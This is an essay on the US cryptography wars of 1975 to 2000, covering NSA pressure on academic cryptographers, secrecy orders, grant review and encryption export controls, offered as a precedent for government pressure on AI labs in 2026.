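# The cryptography wars as a precedent for state coercion of technology companies and AI labs

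## Encryption, the NSA and the government's means of pressure

The cryptography wars, or crypto wars, were a series of disputes in the United States, from about 1975 to 2000, over who may develop, publish, sell and export strong encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications, led the government's side, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) joined it in the early 1990s. University cryptographers, computer companies and civil-liberties groups opposed them. Congress never outlawed civilian encryption. Officials instead applied pressure through patents, grants, export licenses, technical standards and government purchases, and by 2000 they had dropped most of the restrictions. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) dates the wars from 1993, when the White House proposed a telephone chip whose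 keys the government would hold. It also describes officials' attempts to discourage cryptographic research from the 1970s onward, which are part of the same history.

### Keys and key length

Encryption uses a secret value, called a key, to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the older kind of system, called symmetric encryption, the same key scrambles and unscrambles the message, so the sender and receiver must share it before they can write to each other. Armies and embassies sent keys by courier, but a shop and a customer who have never met cannot do this.

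In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography as a way around the problem. Each person makes two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a practical system, RSA. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product takes impractically long. The owner of a private key can also use RSA to sign a document, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Public-key methods are slow, so most products use them only to agree on a fresh symmetric key, which then encrypts the message.

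If a symmetric cipher has no design flaw, an attacker can only try keys until one works. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each added bit doubles the labor, and on average the attacker succeeds halfway through. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, priced the search on a programmable chip that cost about $400 mounted on a card and tested 30 million keys a second. For a 40-bit key the sum is 2^39 ÷ 30,000,000, which comes to about 18,300 seconds, or five hours. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits and takes 2^16 times as long. The same arithmetic extends to 128 bits:

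| Key length | Possible keys | Work compared with 40 bits | Average search on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1 | 5 hours |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 65,536 | 38 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^23 years |

The last figure is about 13 trillion times the age of the universe. More chips shorten the search in proportion, so a 56-bit key that kept out a hacker in the mid-1990s did not keep out a government that could buy enough of them. Blaze and colleagues estimated that an intelligence agency with $300 million to spend on custom chips could find a 56-bit key in 12 seconds. The same machine would need nearly two quadrillion years to find a 128-bit key.

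The group recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use and at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years, since computing power per dollar was doubling every 18 months, which would offset about 14 bits over that time. Both figures assume that nobody finds a shortcut through the cipher, an assumption the group itself admitted most cryptographers would think rash. Every known public-key system has such shortcuts, so its keys must be ten or more times as long for the same protection.

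Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes a computer hardly more work than encrypting with a 40-bit key, so a short key has little engineering purpose in most products. It does let someone with enough chips break the encryption, which is why so much of the political argument was about key length.

### The NSA's two missions

A committee that included former senior officials wrote the fullest official study of the disputes, the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The study describes the NSA's two basic missions as designing strong cryptography for classified information and collecting signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications) against foreign adversaries. The NSA still has both missions, which it calls cybersecurity and signals intelligence, and its protective work now extends to defense contractors.

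Strong civilian encryption helps the NSA's protective mission, because foreign services spy on American companies and the armed forces depend on public telephone networks. The same products hurt its intelligence mission once foreigners buy them. Codebreaking can matter greatly in war, as it did in 1942, when broken Japanese codes allowed the US Navy to concentrate its few ships at Midway. In the 1990s, the National Research Council reported, some foreign traffic was already undecipherable by any known means. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the federal cipher of 1977, reflects both missions. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key and the final version had 56 bits, which made it easier to break, but other changes that the NSA suggested appear to have strengthened the cipher against an attack that few outsiders then knew.

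Even breakable encryption hinders an eavesdropper if everybody uses it. The council's committee illustrated this with a calculation in which one message in 1,000 is interesting, intercepting a message costs *X* and decrypting one costs *Y*. If only the interesting message is encrypted, the agency spends 1,000*X* + *Y* to read it. If all of them are encrypted, the agency must decrypt every message to find the interesting one, which costs 1,000*X* + 1,000*Y*. Default encryption in ordinary office software was therefore a threat to the NSA even where the agency could break the cipher.

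The FBI worked inside the country, needed a judge's permission to tap a telephone, and wanted evidence it could show in court. State and federal judges together approved only about 1,000 wiretaps a year. The NSA listened abroad, to far more traffic and with far fewer legal limits. Export controls addressed the NSA's concern about foreign buyers but did nothing directly about American suspects using American products, so the FBI sought guaranteed access to keys at home.

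### The instruments

Seven means of pressure recur in the disputes. They differ greatly in legal force.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Can the target refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | No; willful disclosure is a crime |
| Research funding | An agency's control of its own grants and contracts | Yes, by going without the money |
| Export licensing | Arms Export Control Act for military items; separate Commerce Department law for civilian items with military uses | Only by not exporting |
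| Standards and purchasing | Brooks Act of 1965 and Computer Security Act of 1987, which govern federal agencies | Yes, at the risk of losing government customers |
| Criminal investigation | Penalty clauses of the export statutes | No, but it can contest any charge in court |
| Court orders | Wiretap law, search warrants, subpoenas, injunctions | No, unless a court sets the order aside |
| Informal requests | None | Yes |

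Patent secrecy is the government's strongest means of control, but it affects the fewest people. *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991) reports that some 50 examiners with security clearances screened private applications and showed the defense agencies any whose publication might harm national security. If an agency found that publication would be harmful, the Commissioner of Patents imposed a secrecy order. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, an order normally lasts one year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. Anyone who knowingly breaks it faces up to two years in prison, a $10,000 fine or both. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. If the two sides cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers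 fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Secrecy orders apply only to patent applications, so the Patent Office cannot impose one on a cryptographer who publishes a paper without filing for a patent.

Export law reaches many more people. The Arms Export Control Act lets the President decide which items count as munitions, and most encryption products did until 1996. Exporting munitions requires a license, and a willful violation now carries up to 20 years in prison, a $1,000,000 fine or both, according to the U.S. Code. The rules cover information as well as goods, so a researcher who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California may have made a "deemed export."

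The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2019) lists the Export Controls Act of 2018 among the main statutes controlling exports of civilian goods with military uses. The act allows the Commerce Department to impose a license requirement on a single company "individually by specific notice" (U.S. Code). The department can send this notice, which practitioners call an is-informed letter, without writing a general rule.

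A court order cannot make a company hand over what it does not have, and this limit shaped the encryption debate of the 1990s. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required telephone carriers to build networks that police could tap with a warrant, but it required them to decrypt a customer's traffic only if they had supplied the encryption and held the means to undo it. A warrant served on a carrier without the key yields only unreadable data. Key escrow, the storing of key copies in advance, appealed to the government because it meant a court order could obtain the key.

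A court can also forbid publication, though US law presumes such prior restraint unconstitutional. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the injunction ended only after a newspaper had printed similar material. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes certain weapons data secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, creates them. No similar statute has ever covered civilian cryptography.

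The government can use standards and purchasing to encourage private firms to adopt a technology without compelling them. The National Research Council noted that buyers treat a federal standard as an endorsement and that large government orders lower prices. DES spread around the world with this help. GOSIP, a federal networking standard, had the same help but failed because the market preferred Internet protocols. Government buying seems to have moved the market only where private customers wanted much the same thing as the government. The government can also exert pressure less visibly through research funding. The NSA was the main supporter of American work on cryptography and communications security, and an agency that wants to keep its expertise to itself can decline to fund outsiders' proposals.

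### Requests, threats and orders

A company can legally refuse a government request to do something the law does not require. In 1992 the government asked AT&T to build a secure telephone around a chip with escrowed keys instead of an ordinary DES chip, and AT&T agreed. Such requests can still be hard to refuse. The National Research Council quoted the chairman of American Airlines, who had accepted President Clinton's proposal for ending a strike in 1993, as saying that telling a president no "requires an awfully good reason".

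The force of an official's threat to penalize refusal depends on whether the official can lawfully impose the penalty, and the target can often find that out by asking a lawyer. In 1977, an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineers' society that a talk by Stanford researchers might violate export law. Stanford consulted its lawyers, and the talk went ahead.

An order, such as a secrecy order, an is-informed letter or an injunction, binds its recipient as soon as it arrives. Disobeying it is itself an offense, whatever the order's merits, and recipients usually comply while they appeal.

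Officials do not always make clear which means of pressure they are using. The National Research Council found that secrecy and overlapping authority had filled the market with "fear, uncertainty, and doubt", and observed that uncertainty can suit policymakers who want to slow a technology down. Its committee left open how much of the uncertainty was deliberate. The NSA also advised the State and Commerce Departments on export licenses for encryption, so a company with a license pending had reason to treat a polite request from the agency as more than a request. In such cases, what the sender could lawfully do to a company that declined is a better guide than the tone of the letter.

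### The disputes from 1975 to 2000

The National Research Council and Kehl and colleagues record most of the main events:

- **1975:** The National Bureau of Standards proposed DES, based on IBM's technology, for government and commercial use.
- **1976:** Diffie and Hellman published public-key cryptography.
- **1977:** DES became a federal standard, and the MIT group devised RSA.
- **1978:** The government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, then lifted it.
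- **1980:** Cryptographers began submitting papers to the NSA for voluntary prepublication review.
- **1987:** The Computer Security Act gave standards for unclassified federal systems to a civilian agency, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- **1991:** Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypts e-mail and files.
- **1993:** The White House announced the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device with escrowed keys.
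- **1994:** The government adopted Clipper's method as a voluntary standard, and Matt Blaze showed that users could evade its access mechanism.
- **1996:** President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to Commerce Department control.
- **1999:** The White House announced the end of nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption products.
- **2000:** The Commerce Department put the new export rules into effect.

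The comparison with frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, became urgent in 2026. That year, the Defense Department and Anthropic entered an open dispute, the government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research.

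## NSA pressure on academic cryptographers, 1975 to 1982

Open research on cryptography began with very few people. Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), a case study for the National Academy of Sciences, still counted only a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked out public-key cryptography without access to secret material, but it still regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). No statute allowed the agency to classify a professor's own ideas, so for several years its officials looked for another way to restrict them.

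### The Meyer letter and the Cornell symposium

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the professional society, which published Hellman's papers. He complained that IEEE groups had been "publishing and exporting technical articles on encryption and cryptology", which he believed fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting munitions. Meyer warned that the society and its authors might face prosecution under the laws on arms trafficking, atomic secrets and classified information. He did not name Hellman, but he listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles. Meyer gave only a home address, but two reporters at *Science*, Deborah Shapley and Gina Kolata, discovered that he worked for the NSA.

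The IEEE was due to hold a symposium at Cornell University that October, with new work by Hellman and two of his Stanford students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. Hellman wrote to John Schwartz, Stanford's counsel. He conceded that secrecy about cryptography had been enormously useful in the Second World War, but argued that businesses had since come to depend on computers and that weak commercial encryption now also threatened national security. He said he had once asked NSA staff which topics he should avoid, and they had refused to tell him.

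Schwartz found two sets of rules on classified information, an executive order and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Neither seemed to prevent anyone from publishing unclassified research on cryptography. The remaining law, the Arms Export Control Act, could be read broadly enough to treat a public talk about algorithms as an export of arms, though a prosecution on that basis might well have failed under the First Amendment. Schwartz concluded that the group could lawfully publish, but noted that "at least one contrary view" existed, namely Meyer's. Hellman recalled Schwartz telling him informally that Stanford would defend him, but that if he lost, it could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

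This opinion arrived three days before the symposium. Students normally present their own work, but Schwartz advised against it. Merkle and Pohlig were not Stanford employees, so the university would have found it harder to justify paying for their defense, and a long court case would do more damage to a doctoral student than to a tenured professor. Both students still wanted to speak, but after talking to their families they agreed to let Hellman speak in their place. On October 10 they stood on the stage while he presented their work, and the government took no action.

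The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the letter and reported in April 1978 that Meyer had written it on his own initiative as an IEEE member, without prompting from any NSA official. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote, cited this finding when he denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarly work. If the finding is correct, the best-known threat of the period was not a government act. The letter still led a university to consult its lawyers and kept two students from presenting their own papers, because nobody outside the government could tell whether the government shared Meyer's reading of the law.

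### The Justice Department's opinion on export law

Government lawyers privately took up that question within a year. On May 11, 1978, John Harmon, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sent a memorandum to Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. Harmon concluded that the arms regulations were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists and mathematicians.

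The U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) restated Harmon's reasoning. The old rules treated almost any discussion of technical data that could reach a foreign national as an export, so they required licenses for a great deal of protected speech. Harmon thought a license requirement for cryptographic information might still be constitutional if the government wrote precise standards for granting and refusing licenses, and if the government itself had to go to court promptly whenever it blocked a disclosure.

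Inman thought the opinion was wrong and told a House subcommittee that it did not bind the NSA. He preferred a 1978 appeals court decision, *United States v. Edler Industries*. Edler, an aerospace company, had given a French firm technical help after the State Department refused it a license. The court held that the government could require a license for such help only if the information related directly and significantly to items on the Munitions List. If the information also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended a prohibited one. The judges sent the case back for a new trial on those terms.

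The Justice Department did not think *Edler* helped the government against academics. The government may regulate a company's work under a contract to help a foreign firm make weapons, including its technical advice, but a mathematician who gives a lecture has no such arrangement. In 1981 the department reviewed a State Department draft that exempted published data and general mathematics. It called the draft a significant improvement but still found the license requirement presumptively unconstitutional for speakers who had no link to a foreign enterprise and merely had reason to believe that their data might go abroad. The courts did not directly address the issue for cryptography until Daniel Bernstein sued in the 1990s.

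Harmon's opinion would have been very useful to the researchers, but neither the Justice Department nor Press released it. The House Committee on Government Operations report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) records that a subcommittee made it public at a hearing in February 1980. For nearly two years, academics had to weigh the risk of a prosecution that the government's own constitutional lawyers had privately advised against.

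### Two secrecy orders

The NSA had firmer legal ground when an inventor applied for a patent. In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee filed an application for an encryption device by George Davida, an associate professor there. Six months later the Patent Office sent Davida a secrecy order, which forbade him to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The order gave no reason, end date or instructions for appeal. A grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that encourages its grantees to publish, had funded Davida's work.

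Werner Baum, the university's chancellor, protested publicly, and the government lifted the order in June 1978. Inman called the order a bureaucratic error, saying that middle managers had requested it and that the material turned out to be in the open literature already. The House Committee on Government Operations rejected that excuse because the act makes the head of the agency responsible for the decision. Inman also denied interfering with academic freedom. He argued that a person who seeks a patent wants to profit from an idea, and he correctly said that a secrecy order would never have come up if Davida had published in a journal instead.

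The other order went to Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle, who had developed a voice scrambler in a garage with their own money. Their Phasorphone was for citizens' band and marine radio. Reason's *Data Privacy*, a magazine feature that strongly favored the inventors, says they expected to sell it for $200, while comparable devices cost several thousand. They applied for a patent in October 1977 and received the order the following April.

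This time Inman made the decision himself. A reader's comment on *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes the agency's internal account. The NSA's research and communications-security directorates both opposed an order. Howard Rosenblum, a senior communications-security official, pointed out that Nicolai had used well-known techniques from open sources and that it was too late to suppress them. The operations directorate, which represented the agency's intelligence mission, considered the device dangerous. Inman sided with operations, deciding to "err on the side of national security".

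Daniel Silver, the NSA's general counsel, told the inventors that the reasons for the secrecy order were classified. They had to request a permit to describe their invention to the consultant who represented them in Washington. For a while they believed that the Army was responsible, but the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy. They took the story to *Science*, which ran it on September 8, 1978, and the Associated Press followed. Senator Warren Magnuson, who had already written to the NSA in June, asked the Secretary of Commerce to give the inventors a hearing. They never got one, but the government withdrew the order on October 11. The NSA explained that the danger was less severe than it had first thought.

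Publicity seems to have mattered in both cases, but more in Seattle. Davida's order had an obvious defect that the NSA would have had to admit once senior staff reviewed it, and press coverage prompted that review. In Seattle, the only known changes between April and October were the news coverage and the senator's interest. Rosenblum had argued against the order on technical grounds at the outset and lost. The courts did not offer a realistic alternative. The House committee found in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

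Nicolai's group spent $30,000 on lawyers to win their fight against the order, on top of the $33,000 they had spent developing the Phasorphone. When the order ended, they had only days left to apply for foreign patents and could afford to file only in Canada. They did not seek a patent on their next product, Cryptext, an encryption device for home computers. In January 1980 the State Department wrote to remind them that they needed a license to export it. The license would have required them to hand over diagrams and keep records of their customers, so they gave up on foreign sales.

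The NSA became more careful in its use of secrecy orders. Inman told Congress in March 1980 that a board of senior employees now had to approve any request for one. An early version of this review had not stopped the Seattle order. The agency had canceled 62 orders in one year, leaving seven, six of them covering inventions more than 40 years old.

### The review of research grants

Most academic cryptographers never filed for a patent, but many needed grants. In 1975 an NSF grantee asked whether the NSA alone had the legal authority to fund cryptographic research. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for this. Two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, nonetheless visited the foundation in April 1977 and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over cryptographic work. When the NSF staff replied that they had already checked and found no such directive, the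 officials said they would have to get a law passed.

The foundation agreed to have NSA experts review the technical quality of proposals, but said it would disregard any recommendation against funding that came without reasons. Three weeks later, Corry described this as an agreement to consider the security implications of grants. The House committee found that the foundation had not agreed to that. The committee could not identify any law, policy or regulation that supported the NSA's claims, and it left open whether the exaggeration was agency policy or the work of individuals.

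Reviewing grant proposals was a poor way to anticipate discoveries. The NSA had approved an earlier NSF grant to Ronald Rivest, which he used to develop RSA. In its internal history, the agency complains that his proposal was so general that nobody spotted the threat. Rivest may not have foreseen the result either, as is common in basic research.

In 1978 the foundation's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested that the NSA could avoid further trouble by running a small program of unclassified university grants, worth perhaps $2 million to $3 million. In 1980 the agency tried to take over particular projects. Inman wrote to the foundation in July and August about new proposals from Leonard Adleman and Rivest. He said that openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and he proposed that the two men talk to the NSA about funding.

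The foundation told Adleman that it would pay only for the part of his project that did not interest the NSA. Inman telephoned him the next day to offer money for his proposal. Adleman did not want it because he had not applied to the NSA and worried that the agency might classify his results and cut off his funds if he objected. He called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies". Rivest was alarmed that the NSA wanted to fund the work at all, because Adleman was studying what makes any computation hard or easy, a basic question in computer science.

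Adleman got his NSF grant in December 1980, with new conditions. He had to report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. If they classified the work, he had to help them secure his notes. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same terms for Rivest because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to colleagues for comment. It negotiated different wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter.

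Both men kept the civilian funding they wanted. Adleman's contract gave the NSA a mandatory delay that it could not have imposed by law. The agency made its first unclassified research award in fiscal 1982, and according to its internal history, Inman also secured a promise from the Office of Naval Research to coordinate grants with the NSA. It is hard to judge how much research this prevented, since funders often do not have to explain why they reject a proposal.

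### Inman's three options

Inman was puzzled that young academics cared so much about encryption, because as far as he knew, almost the only buyers outside governments were drug dealers. He went to California to ask, and researchers at Stanford and Berkeley told him that businesses were putting their affairs on computers and would need protection that the government would not provide. He came to understand their reasons but still feared that foreign governments would adopt the new methods.

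An internal NSA panel told Inman he could do nothing, seek a law that imposed new controls, or try other means such as voluntary cooperation from companies and universities. The panel thought the damage was already too serious for him to do nothing. Inman tried to get a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapons data secret automatically.

Inman argued for new powers in January 1979, in what he called an unprecedented public speech by an NSA director. He admitted that he knew of no legal limit on publishing private cryptographic research inside the United States. He said that any new restriction should cover only a central core of critical information, and that the government should carry the burden of proof, obtain a court's approval, and compensate anyone who lost money because of the restriction. These safeguards resembled those in the Justice Department opinion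 he had argued against.

According to the NSA's history, the bill was "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that touched academic freedom. In *Interview with Martin Hellman* (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014), Hellman recalled warning Inman that courts might strike the law down, and that if they did not, angry academics would "give 100 talks" before submitting a paper. Hellman thought the agency needed researchers to want to help it. He also thought secrecy worked better for nuclear weapons, partly because civilians have no need to know how to build one.

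### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The NSA's only remaining option was voluntary cooperation. After Davida's secrecy order and Inman's call for a dialogue, the American Council on Education, an association of colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. The nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, Davida, and the NSA's new general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. Baum, the former chancellor who had protested on Davida's behalf, chaired the group.

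At the first meeting, in March 1980, Daniel Schwartz asked the group to accept provisionally that published cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. The members would have to take this on faith, because the evidence was secret and they had no clearances. In May they voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of prior restraint, while reserving judgment on whether they wanted one. As late as mid-September, according to the House committee, nobody had given them copies of the 1978 Justice Department opinion, although it was by then public. The opinion was the government's best analysis of whether the restriction they were discussing was legal.

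An early draft was, in its own words, "largely, but not completely, voluntary". It would have let the NSA ask a federal court to stop a publication, or to compel an author to hand over a paper that the agency had heard about but not received. The final plan dropped compulsion. It worked as follows:

1. The NSA consulted the technical societies, decided which subjects to cover, and invited authors to send in their manuscripts.
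2. An author who agreed sent the manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA returned it promptly, with any request for changes, cuts or delay, and gave reasons as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five. The NSA's director appointed two members and the president's science adviser appointed three.
5. The author and the journal then made up their own minds. Neither had any duty to comply, or to take part in the first place.

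Nobody had to stop research in the meantime, unlike under the pause that the NSA reportedly requested from two AI labs in 2026.

By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA had security concerns about two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone was satisfied with the outcome in both cases. This suggests that the scheme burdened most authors very little. The record is weak evidence that the scheme protected any secrets, because authors who expected trouble could choose not to submit their papers, and we do not know what the agency would have lost if the two papers had appeared unchanged.

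Davida alone refused to sign the plan, and he wrote a minority report against any restraints. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. As he had told Congress, a programmer could now turn an abstract procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would become a step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report as expert support for controls. The draft plan's definition covered papers that bore on the government's own codes, but outsiders did not know what those codes were, so they could be sure of complying only if they submitted everything.

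The compulsory system Davida feared did not follow. NSA officials worried instead that the voluntary plan would miss a "blockbuster", a paper that reported a radical advance. Researchers sent their manuscripts to the agency and to a journal at the same time, so other people might already have the result by the time the NSA read it. The risk grew as industry drew more researchers into the field. Wallerstein thought the plan suited cryptography because the field was small, problem papers were rare, and the NSA had the expertise to judge them. He doubted that other sciences met those conditions. Cryptography soon stopped being a small field, and after about a decade the review "fell apart", in Inman's words, because new uses for encryption multiplied so quickly.

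### What Inman and Hellman thought later

In 2014 Inman said that the harm had been smaller than he feared. Outsiders adopted the new cryptography slowly, and foreigners encrypted less of their traffic than the NSA had projected. People at the agency had also told Hellman in the 1980s that his papers had not done grave damage. The figures behind these statements are not public, but Inman had good reason to defend his original warning, so his admission that the harm was smaller deserves some weight. It is best read as applying to the early years. He said that there had been "no demand" for encryption outside governments, yet he also said that a surge in demand had ended the review scheme. Both can be true only if the demand came late, and by the 1990s the NSA faced foreign traffic that it could not read.

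Inman also said that, in hindsight, he would have asked how quickly the researchers could supply systems that protected companies' secrets as well as the government's, instead of guarding the agency's ability to eavesdrop. He was thinking of the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. The argument for protecting civilian systems was available to him at the time. A 1981 study for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, criticized a policy "based on an adversary relationship" and warned that vulnerable civilian networks might themselves threaten national security.

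Hellman's regret was about his motives. In January 1976 two NSA employees told him that his public criticism of the short key in the Data Encryption Standard was mistaken, and that continuing it would gravely harm national security. He suspected they actually thought he was right. While deciding what to do, he had the thought that he should forget what was right because "you've got a tiger by the tail". He believed he had put it aside. Five years later he watched a documentary in which Manhattan Project physicists struggled to explain why they had kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. He concluded that, like them, he had first chosen what he wanted to do and then found reasons for it.

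Hellman still thought it was good that he had published, even for the armed forces, because weak encryption leaves American companies open to foreign spies. But he would have argued differently. He had seized on every point in his favor and tried to discredit the NSA's points even when they were valid. When he joined the National Research Council's study of cryptography in the 1990s, he tried imagining that he alone could set export policy. He still favored freer exports, but he found that he worried much more about terrorists and criminals than he had as a critic.

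Hellman admitted that nothing the government could have told him in the 1970s would have stopped him, because his ego was too involved. But he did not believe that researchers should publish everything. If someone found a fast way to factor large numbers, he said, it would be wrong to release it without first warning the people who ran the affected systems, because everyone who relied on RSA would be exposed. But RSA was in use almost everywhere, and he could not say who those people were.

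## Export controls on encryption products, 1990 to 2000

A company that wanted to sell encryption abroad needed the government's permission, whereas cryptographers could decline to send their papers to the NSA. American computer companies made about half their sales to foreign customers in the 1990s, so the officials who controlled their exports greatly influenced what the companies made.

### Encryption as a munition

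After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of cryptographic equipment were governments and armed forces. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, find it unsurprising that the U.S. government put all such equipment on the Munitions List. Banks and later other businesses started to buy cryptography when computers began to communicate with each other. People on a telephone can recognize each other's voices, but computers need cryptography to establish who is at the other end.

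The US government already had a way to handle exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. It let foreign airlines buy the Boeing 707, although the Air Force flew versions of the same plane, and it judged each export by the plane's equipment and the customer. Encryption was harder to classify. Officials tried to separate civilian from military ciphers by strength, but a cipher that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

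A product's classification determined which department licensed it and under what rules. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of its cryptography study, compares the two systems:

| Rule | Munitions List (State Department) | Commerce Control List (Commerce Department) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Generally a separate license for each export | Often none needed in advance |
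| Deadline for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Broad, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
| Similar foreign products | Officials may ignore them | Officials must consider them |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |

An exporter could ask the State Department to move a product to the Commerce list. The department decided, with advice from the NSA on the product and its likely users. It sometimes refused a license that the NSA was willing to grant, although many companies believed that the NSA decided everything. When an American bank wanted encryption for a branch in China, the State Department held up the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract.

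Officials first loosened the export rules where doing so would do little to hinder eavesdropping. By 1990 the Commerce Department oversaw exports of products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering. Banks could get encryption of any strength for money transactions. Strict controls remained on products that kept everyone else's messages secret.

### Uncertainty and delay

National security officials told the National Research Council's committee that they approved nearly all license applications within days or a few weeks. Companies described a much slower process. They usually discussed a product with the NSA before applying, and they did not apply if the agency indicated that the product would not be approved. If the agency wanted changes, they negotiated, and the official processing time began only when they filed the form. The statistics therefore left out most of the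 refusals and waiting. One company wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts called this a "rubber-stamp" matter, but the company still had no license more than a year later.

The State Department did not have to explain a refusal, and sometimes could not, because the reasons were classified. Companies had no independent body to appeal to. The NSA offered to discuss designs early but would not promise a license for a product that did not yet exist. Many companies responded by staying well within the limits. One removed all the cryptography from a product, including identity-checking features that the rules exempted. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for verifying users on a network, stripped out its encryption code. The State Department and the NSA also claimed control over products that contained no encryption but had a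 socket where a customer could plug some in, although the regulations did not mention sockets.

Nobody was sure what counted as an export on the Internet. In March 1994 a State Department official suggested two ways to post encryption software legally. The owner could block computers outside the United States and Canada, or keep the software in a file whose name changed every few minutes and post the current name beside a notice restricting the software's use to those two countries. Under its own rules, the department did not have to follow this advice, even in dealing with the person who had asked for it. The legal risk was real, since prosecutors were then investigating Phil Zimmermann after someone else posted his e-mail program PGP online.

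Small companies suffered most, because they had neither export lawyers nor contacts in Washington. Larger companies had reasons to keep quiet, and some firms would speak to the National Research Council's committee only in confidence because they feared that open criticism might hurt their next license application or defense contract. The council warned against treating their silence as support for the controls. Uncertainty also affected products that officials never reviewed, because companies that censored themselves had no refusal to challenge.

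### The 40-bit bargain of 1992

In 1992 the software industry obtained a more predictable rule by accepting weak encryption. Diffie and Landau describe a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. The NSA's own chronology names the Software Publishers Association as the industry's side. A mass-market program would move automatically to the Commerce list if it met these main conditions:

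- It encrypted data with RC2 or RC4, two ciphers belonging to RSA Data Security, using a 40-bit key.
- If it used a public-key method to exchange that key, the public key had no more than 512 bits.
- Neither the user nor another program could alter the encryption or the handling of keys.
- It passed a test in which the State Department supplied sample data and a key, the company encrypted the data, and the department checked the result.

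The State Department published the conditions in a newsletter instead of the Federal Register, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

The National Research Council's committee looked for an analysis that justified the 40-bit limit and could not find one. It concluded that the limit was probably a political compromise. Diffie and Landau estimated that a 1992 personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month, which was too soon for a company protecting its product plans or personnel files. The NSA had reason to dislike the limit too, since even weak encryption, if widely used, would keep its equipment from deciding quickly which messages to record. But if the limit stayed at 40 bits, the compromise would favor the NSA over time, because faster chips made such keys easier to break every year.

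### One product for two markets

No law limited the strength of encryption that Americans could buy domestically. But most of them got encryption as part of other software, which its makers also sold abroad.

Netscape's Navigator, a popular web browser, came in two editions. Anyone in the world could download the Internet edition, so Netscape limited it to 40-bit keys to meet the export rules. The boxed edition, sold in the United States and Canada, used 128-bit keys by default when it connected to an American server. Downloading was much easier than buying a box, so the 40-bit edition became far more common even among Americans, who could legally use the stronger one. Microsoft similarly shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module, but the committee expected that many would not.

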